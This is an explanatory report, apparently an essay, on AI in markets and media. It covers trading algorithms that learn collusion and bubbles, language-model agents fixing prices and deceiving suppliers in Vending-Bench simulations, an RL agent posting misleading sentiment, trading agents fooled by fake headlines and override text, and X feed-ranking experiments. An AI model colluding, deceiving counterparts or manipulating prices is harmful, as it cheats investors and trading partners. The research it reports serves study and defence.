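When trend-following was strong, these programs learned to create bubbles. They started from a real rise in the asset's value, bought together until the price overshot, and sold together as it came back down. Suppose good news raises an asset's value from 100 to 110. The programs buy at an average of 106, trend-followers carry the price on to 120, and the programs sell at an average of 115. They make 9 on each unit. A trader who bought at 106 and waited for the price to settle at 110 would make only 4, and a trend-follower who bought at 118 would lose 8. The scheme also works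 in reverse, with the programs driving the price below the asset's value.

Coordinating on a bubble is harder than coordinating on restraint. Once the price reaches 120, each program would do better to sell before the other. Punishing a program is also difficult if it deviates so early that no large bubble forms. Dou reports that the programs overcame both obstacles with a layered version of the price trigger, again without communicating.

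This is closer to manipulation than anything in the collusion study, because the false price is the source of the profit, not a side effect. The programs also resemble the feeds that shift their viewers' tastes, because they earn more by changing what trend-followers do than by predicting it. The trend-followers see only a rising price. A human trader could achieve much the same by spreading false news, but these programs do it through their orders alone.

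The result depends on how strongly the trend-followers respond. Real trend-followers might give up after enough losses or learn to sell earlier. A simulation can't show how often real markets contain traders who are this easy to exploit.

### Language models that fix prices in writing

Large language models, unlike Q-learning programs, can propose deals, and they have repeatedly agreed to fix prices in *Vending-Bench 2*, a business simulation run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The simulation gives a model a vending machine business to run for a simulated year and scores it on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and compete for customers.

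Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in Andon Labs' business simulation, Vending-Bench Arena. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often. But in June, the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion in the Arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

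In July's games, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Suppose each machine would have sold 100 bottles at the agreed price, for a profit of $65. If the one-cent difference drew all 300 customers to Sol, it would earn 300 × $0.64 = $192. Sol's proposal tricked the other sellers more than the customers. The Q-learning programs kept to their arrangement because breaking it set off a punishment, whereas Sol's rivals had only promised to keep their prices up, which gave Sol an opportunity to undercut them.

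The test's set-up encouraged aggressive dealing. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* notes that each model's only mission was to make more money than the others. Agents could report problems to management, but every report got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon". This behaviour might be less common in a company that had a working compliance department or whose instructions ruled out price-fixing.

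Developers can also change the behaviour from one version to the next. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either. All three still deceived suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00.

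Opus 5.5 also made less money than Opus 5, averaging $9,235 against $11,182. But those figures come from solo runs with no competitor to collude with, so they do not measure what refusing to fix prices costs. The Arena results come from a handful of games, too few to predict how often such agents would collude in a real business.

### From simulations to real markets

Aaron Brown, a finance writer and former risk manager at the investment firm AQR, objects that there is no collusion without agreement. The dispute is partly about what "collusion" means. Dou and colleagues define it as behaviour in which traders earn more than they would under competition, and each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. This definition doesn't require an agreement, and the people on the losing side are no better off without one.

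Brown's objection is stronger in noisy markets, where programs do not react to each other and each avoids large orders because of its own past losses. A human trader who did that would simply seem cautious. But when programs use a price trigger, each program's restraint depends on how the other responds, which is much of what people mean by collusion, even if nobody proposed it.

The simulated market is also far simpler than a real one. It has two speculators who know the asset's value perfectly, and its conditions never change. A real market has many firms with different information, and new ones can enter. Dou and colleagues found that collusion persisted when the two programs learned at different speeds, and when the market maker also used Q-learning. But they tested only a few close relatives of one basic algorithm, and they acknowledge that real trading firms may use others. They describe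 the work as a qualitative proof of concept, so the 10% is not an estimate of what real investors lose.

Goldstein is bolder about how widely the findings apply, calling them "quite credible" for real markets. Experiments on people always raise the question of external validity, which is whether the subjects would behave the same way outside the laboratory. Goldstein argues that such concerns "are unlikely to arise" with AI agents, because they do not know the difference between the laboratory and the world outside it. The slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026), make the weaker claim that AI experiments are "less subject to external validity concerns".

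Although a Q-learning program certainly won't act differently because a researcher is watching, external validity also requires the laboratory to resemble the market, since a program that learns from experience will learn something else in a different market. The time needed for learning illustrates the problem. A stock exchange that opens for 6.5 hours a day, 252 days a year, provides about 5.9 million seconds of trading annually. At one decision per second, a program would need more than three years to complete the shortest run, of 20 million rounds, and about 8,500 years to complete the longest, of 50 billion. At one decision per millisecond, the shortest would take less than a day and the longest about eight and a half years, and the market would have to stay much the same throughout.

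Firms can speed up learning by training programs in their own simulators, but those contain only guesses about rivals' programs. Collusion would be easier if many firms bought similar software from the same supplier, a possibility that Dou and colleagues take seriously. The claim that programs cannot distinguish a test from real trading fails for language models, which can reason about whether they are in a test.

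Nobody has documented a case of trading programs learning to collude in a live financial market. Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* (2023) reported no evidence of it when an early version of the research came out. Dou and colleagues recount that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said machines in high-frequency trading were already showing cooperative behaviour, but his statement does not identify a specific case.

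The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because researchers have little chance of finding one. Goldstein points out that they have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Even with such data, they would have to estimate what prices would have been under competition, and an excess profit of 10% could easily be mistaken for skill. Research on shops and other sellers is more advanced, because their prices are public. Dou and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations that found pricing algorithms can lead to higher prices.

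### Laws that look for an agreement or an intention

Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Firms that merely watch each other's prices and respond do not break it. Regulators have accepted this partly because people struggle to keep a cartel going without talking, so serious cases usually leave messages or witnesses. Goldstein argues that programs remove that safeguard and that the legal approach may have to change.

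American law on market manipulation generally depends on intent, which works when a person designs a program to deceive. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, was convicted in 2015 of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. The programmer who built Coscia's software testified that Coscia wanted orders that would act "like a decoy". If a firm tells a Q-learning program only to make money, there is no such instruction to show intent.

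The EU's Market Abuse Regulation relies less on intent. It covers trades that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about a price, so a regulator can act without proving what the trader intended. The regulation could cover the bubbles in the planning study, but probably not the restrained trading in the collusion study, because a trader has no duty to place larger orders and a small order is not misleading. A law that banned the result instead would be hard to apply in the noisy-market case, where an illegally collusive program and a merely timid one could place identical orders.

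Language-model agents pose an easier problem in this respect, because a message proposing a minimum price of $2.15 is the kind of evidence that competition authorities look for. It is harder to decide how far a company is responsible for a deal that its agent made and no employee saw. Since 2025, firms overseen by India's securities regulator, SEBI, have been solely responsible for the output of the AI tools they use, whether they built or bought them.

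Central bankers worry more about crashes than about excess profits. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It also warned that models could collude or manipulate prices without their managers intending it or knowing. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, returned to the risks in June 2026, and the Bank issued a further warning in November. In a 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall, then a member of the committee, had argued that firms should test trading agents in simulated markets alongside other agents and tightly limit the losses they can run up. Testing agents together matters because if a firm tested its program alone, neither kind of collusion that Dou and colleagues found would show up as excess profit.

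The Bank has also studied a market-wide "off switch" for trading programs. European rules already require a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, but that helps only if the firm knows its program is at fault. In a bubble like those in the planning study, several firms' programs would be trading together, and each might look normal to its owner. Someone watching the whole market would have a better chance of noticing the problem. But a market-wide switch needs an alarm, and steady collusion produces no sudden price movement to set one off. Stopping every program would also stop the market makers' programs, which could leave investors with nobody to sell to while prices were falling.

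## False news that moves markets

A false report can move a price even if its author never trades, because the people and programs that read it trade on it. They may not know who wrote the report or what the writer stands to gain. Language models have made convincing reports easy to write, and some investors now let these models read the news and trade on it.

### Real episodes since 2013

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The main American share indexes fell by about 1% within minutes. KQED (2013) cites a Reuters estimate that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reports that the fall and recovery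 together took three or four minutes and that AP staff disclosed the hack within ten minutes. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group supporting President Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility. AI played no known part in the tweet, but according to a Reuters report in the Daily Maverick, some traders blamed automatic trading for the sharp fall and rebound.

AI probably made the picture that circulated on 22 May 2023, which appeared to show black smoke near the Pentagon. Marcelo (2023) reported for the Associated Press that experts saw telltale signs of AI generation. The S&P 500 slipped by about 0.3%, and The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023) describes a ten-minute dip. The local fire department and the Pentagon's police denied that anything had happened. An index can easily move by 0.3% for other reasons, and the fact-checking site Snopes wrote only that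 the picture "may have caused" the fall.

A much larger swing, on 7 April 2025, apparently began with a misunderstanding. Shares were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs when posts on X claimed that his economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, had said a 90-day pause was under consideration. Hassett had not said this in his Fox News interview that morning. An account called Walter Bloomberg, which has over 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, repeated the claim. According to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, a CNBC anchor read the claim aloud at about 10:15, an employee who wrongly thought colleagues had confirmed it put it on screen by 10:18, and Reuters distributed it at 10:20, citing CNBC.

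The market's value swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to Michigan Public (2025). An investor who looked for a second source at 10:21 would have found both CNBC and Reuters repeating the same mistake. CNBC broadcast the White House's denial at 10:33.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the X account of the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, falsely announced that the US Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. The post disappeared within minutes, and the Energy Department said staff had miscaptioned a video. US crude oil fell by as much as 19%, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Caught Pushing Bogus Oil Tanker Claim*. But NDTV's *US' Claim, Iran's Refusal And A U-Turn* notes that prices were already falling after Trump hinted that the war might end soon, so the post can't explain the whole drop.

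Criminals have also used AI to invent market news. Christopher Woolcott bought a large stake in Touchstone Exploration, an oil and gas company, then staged a £154 million takeover bid using false identities and documents forged with ChatGPT. He stood to gain up to £70,000, according to the FCA's *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company*. Touchstone realised the bid was fake, and in November 2026 a judge gave him a suspended two-year sentence.

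Some false reports have no effect even when they appear in a trusted place. In late 2026, the London Stock Exchange's website automatically displayed two notices claiming that Scottish Mortgage, a £21.9 billion investment fund, was preparing to liquidate. The fund's share price did not react, according to UA.News' *London Stock Exchange removes false fund liquidation reports*.

AI thus probably played a role in only the smallest of the real market moves. The 2013 and 2025 reports moved markets because they came through trusted news organisations and, in 2025, because investors were desperate for good news.

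### An agent rewarded only for profit

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), David Byrd tested whether a trading program could learn to use social media posts for its own benefit. He replayed five days of real orders for eight stocks and one fund through a simulated exchange. Small versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 wrote more than 500,000 posts about those orders. Byrd kept the feed offline so that no real investor could read it.

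One trader in the simulation relied on this feed. About once a minute, it sampled recent posts and had another language model label each one positive, neutral or negative, with a confidence between 0 and 1. It added up the confidences for each label and traded on the label with the highest total. For example, one negative post with a confidence of 0.95 would outweigh one positive post at 0.90. A second positive post at 0.60 would raise the positive total to 1.50, and the trader would expect the price to rise instead.

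Byrd trained the second trader with reinforcement learning. Roughly every 30 seconds, it chose two numbers, one for how many shares to buy or sell and one for how positive or negative to sound about the stock. Llama turned the second number into a post. The trader's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio since its last action, and nothing in the reward favoured honest posts. Byrd never instructed the trader to mislead anyone, and it had no information about what its two numbers meant.

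When its posts reached the feed, the trader's average daily profit rose by 50%, from about $533 to $803, with gains on seven of the nine symbols. Byrd concludes that the trader learned to choose the sentiment of its posts to make the other trader move the price in its favour. This made the posts misleading, and some also contained invented facts. One described a sale of 10,000 shares that had not happened and accused other traders of a "pump and dump", a fraud in which someone promotes a share they own to raise its price and then sells it.

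The size of the gain is uncertain. Daily profits had a standard deviation of more than $1,300 for seven of the nine symbols, and Byrd measured them on the same hour of data the agent had trained on. The trader that read the feed lost about $2.50 more a day, while the other trader made an extra $270. Most of that gain presumably came from the replayed orders, whose original owners could not react to the new prices.

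The feed-reading trader also never learned to distrust its source, whereas real traders do. *Why oil markets are ignoring Trump's "truths"* (Davis and Geman, 2026) compared oil prices in the five minutes before and after Trump's posts about Iran and found that the reactions had been shrinking. Byrd proposes a follow-up in which the feed-reading trader learns too, to find out how much manipulation it takes before that trader ignores the feed. So far, the experiment shows that a program pursuing only profit can discover this kind of manipulation, as other programs have discovered how to manipulate prices through their orders.

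### Language models that sell on a single headline

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested whether language models would sell shares in response to an unsourced headline. Each model held 300 shares in a company and received recent prices, sometimes with a headline saying that regulators were investigating the company. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they received the headline, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

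The researchers also tested the models on old hoaxes. All three sold on a version of the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000. On the 2013 AP tweet and the 2023 Pentagon report, DeepSeek and Gemini sold at least 90% of the time, but Luna almost always held its shares and usually answered that the news needed confirmation. The test's version of the AP tweet replaced Obama's name with "the President". When the researchers restored his name, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, mostly because it recognised the hoax, which would not protect it from a new one.

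A companion study, *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), covered about 10,000 decisions on 15 stocks. Fabricated news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for text that tried to override its instructions. An agent told to trade on news has a reason to ignore a strange command but not a plausible report. Some false claims went from always working to never working when the researchers removed superficial signs of credibility but left the claims themselves unchanged.

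Most of those tests used GPT-4o mini, a small, old model. Larger models resisted some kinds of manipulation, but neither GPT-4o nor GPT-5 reliably resisted false factual reports. The attacks' success rate also varies with the test. *AutoRedTrader* (2026), which refined its misinformation using the target's responses, succeeded in only 26.67% of attempts on Bitcoin data.

### From many sales to a crash

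Wang and Saxena then placed up to 800 such agents, each managing 300 shares for one investor, in a simulated market for a single asset worth $100. Other traders, who knew that value, bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price fell below it. Under steady selling, the price therefore settles roughly where

shares sold per second = 80 × (100 − price)

Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means selling 200 a second, which should lower the price by 200 / 80 = $2.50. The simulated fall was 2.6%. The agents sold faster, because each made a decision every four minutes. If 14 out of 15 agents see a false headline and sell everything, 400 agents sell 112,000 shares in four minutes, or 467 a second, and the formula gives a fall of about $5.80. The actual fall averaged 9.6%, because each agent sold all its shares in one order and orders moved the price more as the market became more volatile.

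The damage rose steeply with the number of agents. Without any agents, the false headline lowered the price by 0.1%. It caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300. The price recovered within minutes, but the investors did not get back what their agents had lost by selling at low prices. They lost 5.2% of their holdings with 400 agents and 10.5% with 800. Someone who had bet on a fall would have profited without taking control of any agents.

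These numbers describe a thinly traded stock. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the 150,000 agent-run accounts that the American broker Robinhood reported by September 2026, but those accounts would all have to hold the same stock and respond in the same way. The timing of the agents' decisions also mattered. When each agent acted at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did in 97%.

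### Why correlated readers are the main concern

If traders make unrelated mistakes, some buy when others sell, and the errors mostly cancel out. Shared mistakes do not. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a standard formula for the variance of the average error of N traders:

variance = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Here σ² is the variance of one trader's error and ρ is the average correlation between two traders' errors. The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second does not. If σ² = 1 and N = 1,000, the variance is 0.001 when the errors are unrelated and about 0.5 when ρ is 0.5, so in the second case a thousand traders cancel out their errors no better than two independent ones.

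Ross and colleagues measured this correlation by giving seven language models the same 64 trading situations and comparing the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value did not explain. By their estimate, averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half the variance in that part. More capable models behaved more alike, and whether the same company had built them made no significant difference. Spreading money across agents from several companies therefore protects an investor less than expected.

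Agreement among language models makes prices more accurate when their information is right. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices followed the true value more closely as models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every model received the same false commentary, saying that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, pricing errors grew with the models' share of the market. When the models did all the trading, the errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price towards the true value.

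This test was severe because the commentary also included instructions to trade on the lower value, and it continued for all 100 rounds with no correction. That is closer to a false story that lasts for weeks than to a tweet that its apparent source denies within ten minutes.

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which traders talk to each other and planted agents promote a stock in order to sell it. The share of planted agents needed for an even chance of market failure fell from 4.7% among 100 traders to 2.2% among 2,000, or from about 5 agents to 44. Letting messages reach more traders lowered this share, while making traders more inclined to follow others had little effect. The researchers chose the thresholds for "failure" for their simulator, so the percentages do not carry over to real exchanges.

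People also read the same sources, as the 2025 market swing showed, but they differ in how quickly they see a headline, whether they believe it and how much they sell. Thousands of copies of one model can lack those differences.

### Safeguards and what the simulations leave out

The safeguards that worked best in Wang and Saxena's market did not depend on the model's judgement. A rule that automatically froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall cut the average drop with 400 agents from 9.6% to 1.1%. For agents that traded on price changes, the freeze also interrupted normal trading between 0.6 and 2.4 times per quiet hour. Stopping any agent that had lost 3% reduced the average drop to 3.6%. But when a 3% loss instead triggered an automatic sale, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 market shocks, because each wave of sales triggered the next.

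Requiring a second source eliminated the headline's effect, as long as it was independent of the first. When this check failed for half of the 400 agents, 88% of runs still ended in a crash. The trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 runs with the false headline. The rule compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents sold slowly enough that the average fell too.

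How often false news succeeds also depends on how the agent is organised. In the companion study, Wang and Saxena found that it succeeded 74% of the time when several models debated as equals, but only 9% when they reported to one that made the decision.

Real markets have defences that these simulations leave out. Journalists and officials issue corrections, and professional traders learn which sources to distrust. American and European rules already require limits on automated orders. Such defences help explain why prices recovered within minutes in 2013 and 2023. The simulations also make bargain hunting easier than it is, because the simulated buyers always know the asset's true value. In 2013, anyone who bought during the fall first had to decide whether the White House had really been attacked.

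A quick recovery protects only investors who didn't sell during the dip, and an AI trading agent can sell before the false report is corrected. None of the 15 published agent designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed both checks where a report came from and looks for a second source before trading.

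## X's ranked feed and its users' political views

A social media feed can influence its readers without showing them anything false, because its ranking decides which posts they see. Records of what people read and clicked can't show whether this changes their politics, since people also seek out posts that match their opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning nearly 5,000 Americans to one of X's two feeds. Seven weeks on the ranked feed moved some opinions to the right, and switching away from it did not move them back.

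### Two experiments in one

In 2023, X let users choose between two tabs. "Following" showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. "For you" ranked posts to increase engagement, hid some of them and added others from accounts the user did not follow. The researchers could therefore run the experiment without X's help, by paying people to stay on one tab.

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 of them completed a first survey, and 4,965 completed a second one about seven weeks later. Each person had an equal chance of being assigned either feed and was paid $2.50 for using it and completing the second survey. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

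Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so random assignment created two experiments. Roughly half of the approximately 1,200 chronological users switched the ranking on, and roughly half of the approximately 3,760 ranked users switched it off. In both cases, the researchers compared the people who switched with those who had started on the same feed and stayed there.

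### How far opinions moved

The first three columns of figures are for people who started on the chronological feed. The last column gives the change among people who started on the ranked feed and switched it off. None of these changes is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched ranking on | Difference in points (95% interval) | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
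| Shares Republican policy priorities (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |

The 4.7 points in the first row do not mean that 4.7% of users became Republicans. Each person received a score for how far their priorities matched issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The typical scores were 0, a third, two thirds and 1. An average rise of 4.7 points is what would result if 14 people in every 100 moved up by one third and nobody else changed:

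14 × 33.3 / 100 ≈ 4.7

It would also result if about 5 people in 100 moved from 0 to 1. The 95% interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. At its lower end, about 2 people in 100 would have moved up by one third, and at its upper end 26 would have. The second row is easier to read because it counts people. For every 18 users who switched the ranking on, about one more found the investigations unacceptable.

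With so many survey questions, a few could show a change by chance. Gauthier and colleagues therefore combined the answers to all the questions about policy and current news into one index, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 55th percentile.

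Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, that such effects are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks, while people use these feeds for years. The effect may not keep growing at that rate. After seven weeks, the people who had switched the ranking on gave much the same answers as long-standing users of the ranked feed. Their average score on Republican priorities was 42.5%, against 43.3% for the long-standing users, and 40.9% lacked a positive view of Zelensky, against 41.0%. This would fit an effect that appears quickly and then levels off. But the long-standing users were slightly younger and less likely to have a degree, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

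A combined measure of party loyalty and hostility between the parties changed by −0.004 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, and users' life satisfaction did not change either. Opinions about a current investigation or a foreign leader are probably easier to shift in a few weeks than loyalty to a party someone has supported for decades.

The shift in views seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. This split is tentative because the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

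### Why switching the ranking off did not reverse the shift

When users of the ranked feed switched to the chronological feed, the same index of opinions moved only 0.017 standard deviations in the conservative direction. The published p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A reversal as large as the original shift would be −0.12, far outside that range. Too little data alone therefore doesn't explain the lack of a reversal, and this group was about three times as large as the other.

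Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduces users to political activists, and some users follow them. A user who later returns to the chronological feed still sees those activists, because that feed shows every account the user follows.

A few new accounts can change a chronological feed considerably. Suppose a user follows 40 accounts that each post twice a day, then adds four activists who each post ten times a day. The activists are one in eleven of the accounts but write 40 of the 120 daily posts, or a third of the feed.

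To see what the ranking promoted, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model labelled each post's political leaning and the type of account that wrote it. Posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations wrote 11.3% of the posts in the ranked feed and 26.7% in the chronological one, while political activists wrote 27.3% and 21.5% respectively. Roland Hodler, another of the researchers, found it "shocking" that the algorithm favoured simplistic statements by activists over good journalism, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026).

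The political tilt was much smaller than the loss of news. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% of the feed, and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. The ranked feed still had almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, in a sample with about twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

The lists of followed accounts fit the explanation better. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched the ranking on followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. The increase was clearest for conservative activists, while the number following liberal accounts or news outlets did not change significantly. After the experiment, the "Following" tab of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. This was an estimated increase of 9.0 percentage points, with a wide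 95% interval (2.6 to 15.5).

This account does not easily explain whose opinions changed. The ranking raised the conservative share of political posts in Democrats' feeds from 5.4% to 9.3%, yet their opinions barely moved. Among Republicans and independents, whose opinions did move, the share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. So either who receives a feed matters more than what it adds, or something other than the political balance changed opinions, such as the loss of news.

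The experiment did not randomly assign people to follow activists, so it does not prove that following them caused the change of opinion. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways that the surveys did not measure. Someone who wants more control over their feed might react more strongly to losing it. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and other recorded traits, and the asymmetry remained, but they could not match the groups on personality.

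If the explanation is right, turning off the ranked feed would come too late for many users. European law gives people a right to a feed that does not rely on profiling, but switching to one would not remove the accounts they had already followed because of the ranking.

### Meta's experiments around the 2020 election

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no political effect. Meta, which owns both, worked with outside academics on a series of tests around the 2020 US presidential election. In one test, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language.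 Their political knowledge, hostility to the other party and other main attitudes did not change significantly.

Other teams kept the ranking but changed what went into it. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes an experiment that removed reshared posts, which reduced the amount of political news people saw without changing polarisation. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports an experiment that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. The researchers found no measurable change in any of the eight attitudes they had chosen in advance.

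These results conflict with the X experiment less than they first appear to. Guess and colleagues tested only the effect of leaving a ranked feed. When Gauthier and colleagues tested that on X, they also found no effect on opinions. Both teams measured hostility between the parties and found no change. The X experiment's new result came from switching the ranking on, which the Meta researchers did not test.

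The accounts people follow could thus explain Meta's results, but a simpler possible explanation is that Facebook's ranking never moved political opinions much. Politics and news make up only a small part of what people see on Facebook, and many people had firm views by the autumn of 2020. In *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the outside academics, acknowledged that they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that a few months might be too short, that the platforms had already existed for years, or that people had other sources of information. Only the second suggestion resembles the explanation from X.

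Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some indirect support for that explanation, because those people also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, before the 2020 election, deactivation seemed to lower support for Trump, but the result did not meet the significance threshold set in advance.

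Meta also changed its ranking while the experiment was running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues count 63 temporary "break-glass" changes Meta made to limit false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of the changes, so the emergency measures could account for much of the difference. They did not re-examine the results on political attitudes, but the experiment may have compared the chronological feed with a version of Facebook's ranking that limited misinformation more than usual.

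Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, the professor appointed to observe the project, who called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence. The X researchers had no company partner, so they had a smaller sample and relied mostly on participants' own reports of which feed they used. They also could not tell whether X changed its ranking during those seven weeks.

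Neither experiment could detect a change that affects everybody. If a ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may learn to write more of them, and people on a chronological feed will read those posts too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) raises this point about the Meta results. Its own test on Twitter compared people's reactions to posts from the ranked and chronological feeds. The posts the ranking selected left people with a worse opinion of the other political side.

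### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching a feed's ranking on or off changes many things at once, including the amount of news, entertainment and politics in the feed. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only users' exposure to partisan animosity. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their ranked feed on X within seconds after it loaded.

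An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), explains the method. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants normally saw. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their usual feed.

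Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. But the two halves of the experiment gave consistent results, which did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans.

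The University of Washington's *Social media research tool can reduce polarization* (2025) equates the two-point change with about three years of change in American attitudes. This makes the effect sound larger than it may be, since it implies that national attitudes change by only about 0.7 points a year. The researchers last measured attitudes the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the warmth lasted. The extension also affected people's anger and sadness while they were scrolling, but these effects were gone by the final survey.

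A feed can affect hostility between the parties, even though switching on X's full ranking for seven weeks in 2023 had no detectable effect on it. Piccardi and colleagues changed hostility in a week. The most likely reason for the difference is that they removed about 91% of the hostile posts people would have seen, while X's ranking changes the mix of posts far less.

Users can easily miss such a change. In their experiment, 74% of participants said afterwards that they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Participants knew they were in a study, so ordinary users would have even less reason to suspect such a change. Engagement did not fall significantly either, so a platform might be able to demote hostile posts without losing much business, or promote them without an obvious jump in its figures.

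### Facebook's experiment on emotions

Facebook had altered people's feeds for research much earlier, without telling them. For a week in January 2012, it randomly left some posts containing positive or negative words out of the feeds of 689,003 users. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had both been at Cornell University. They concluded that emotions can spread through a social network without people's awareness.

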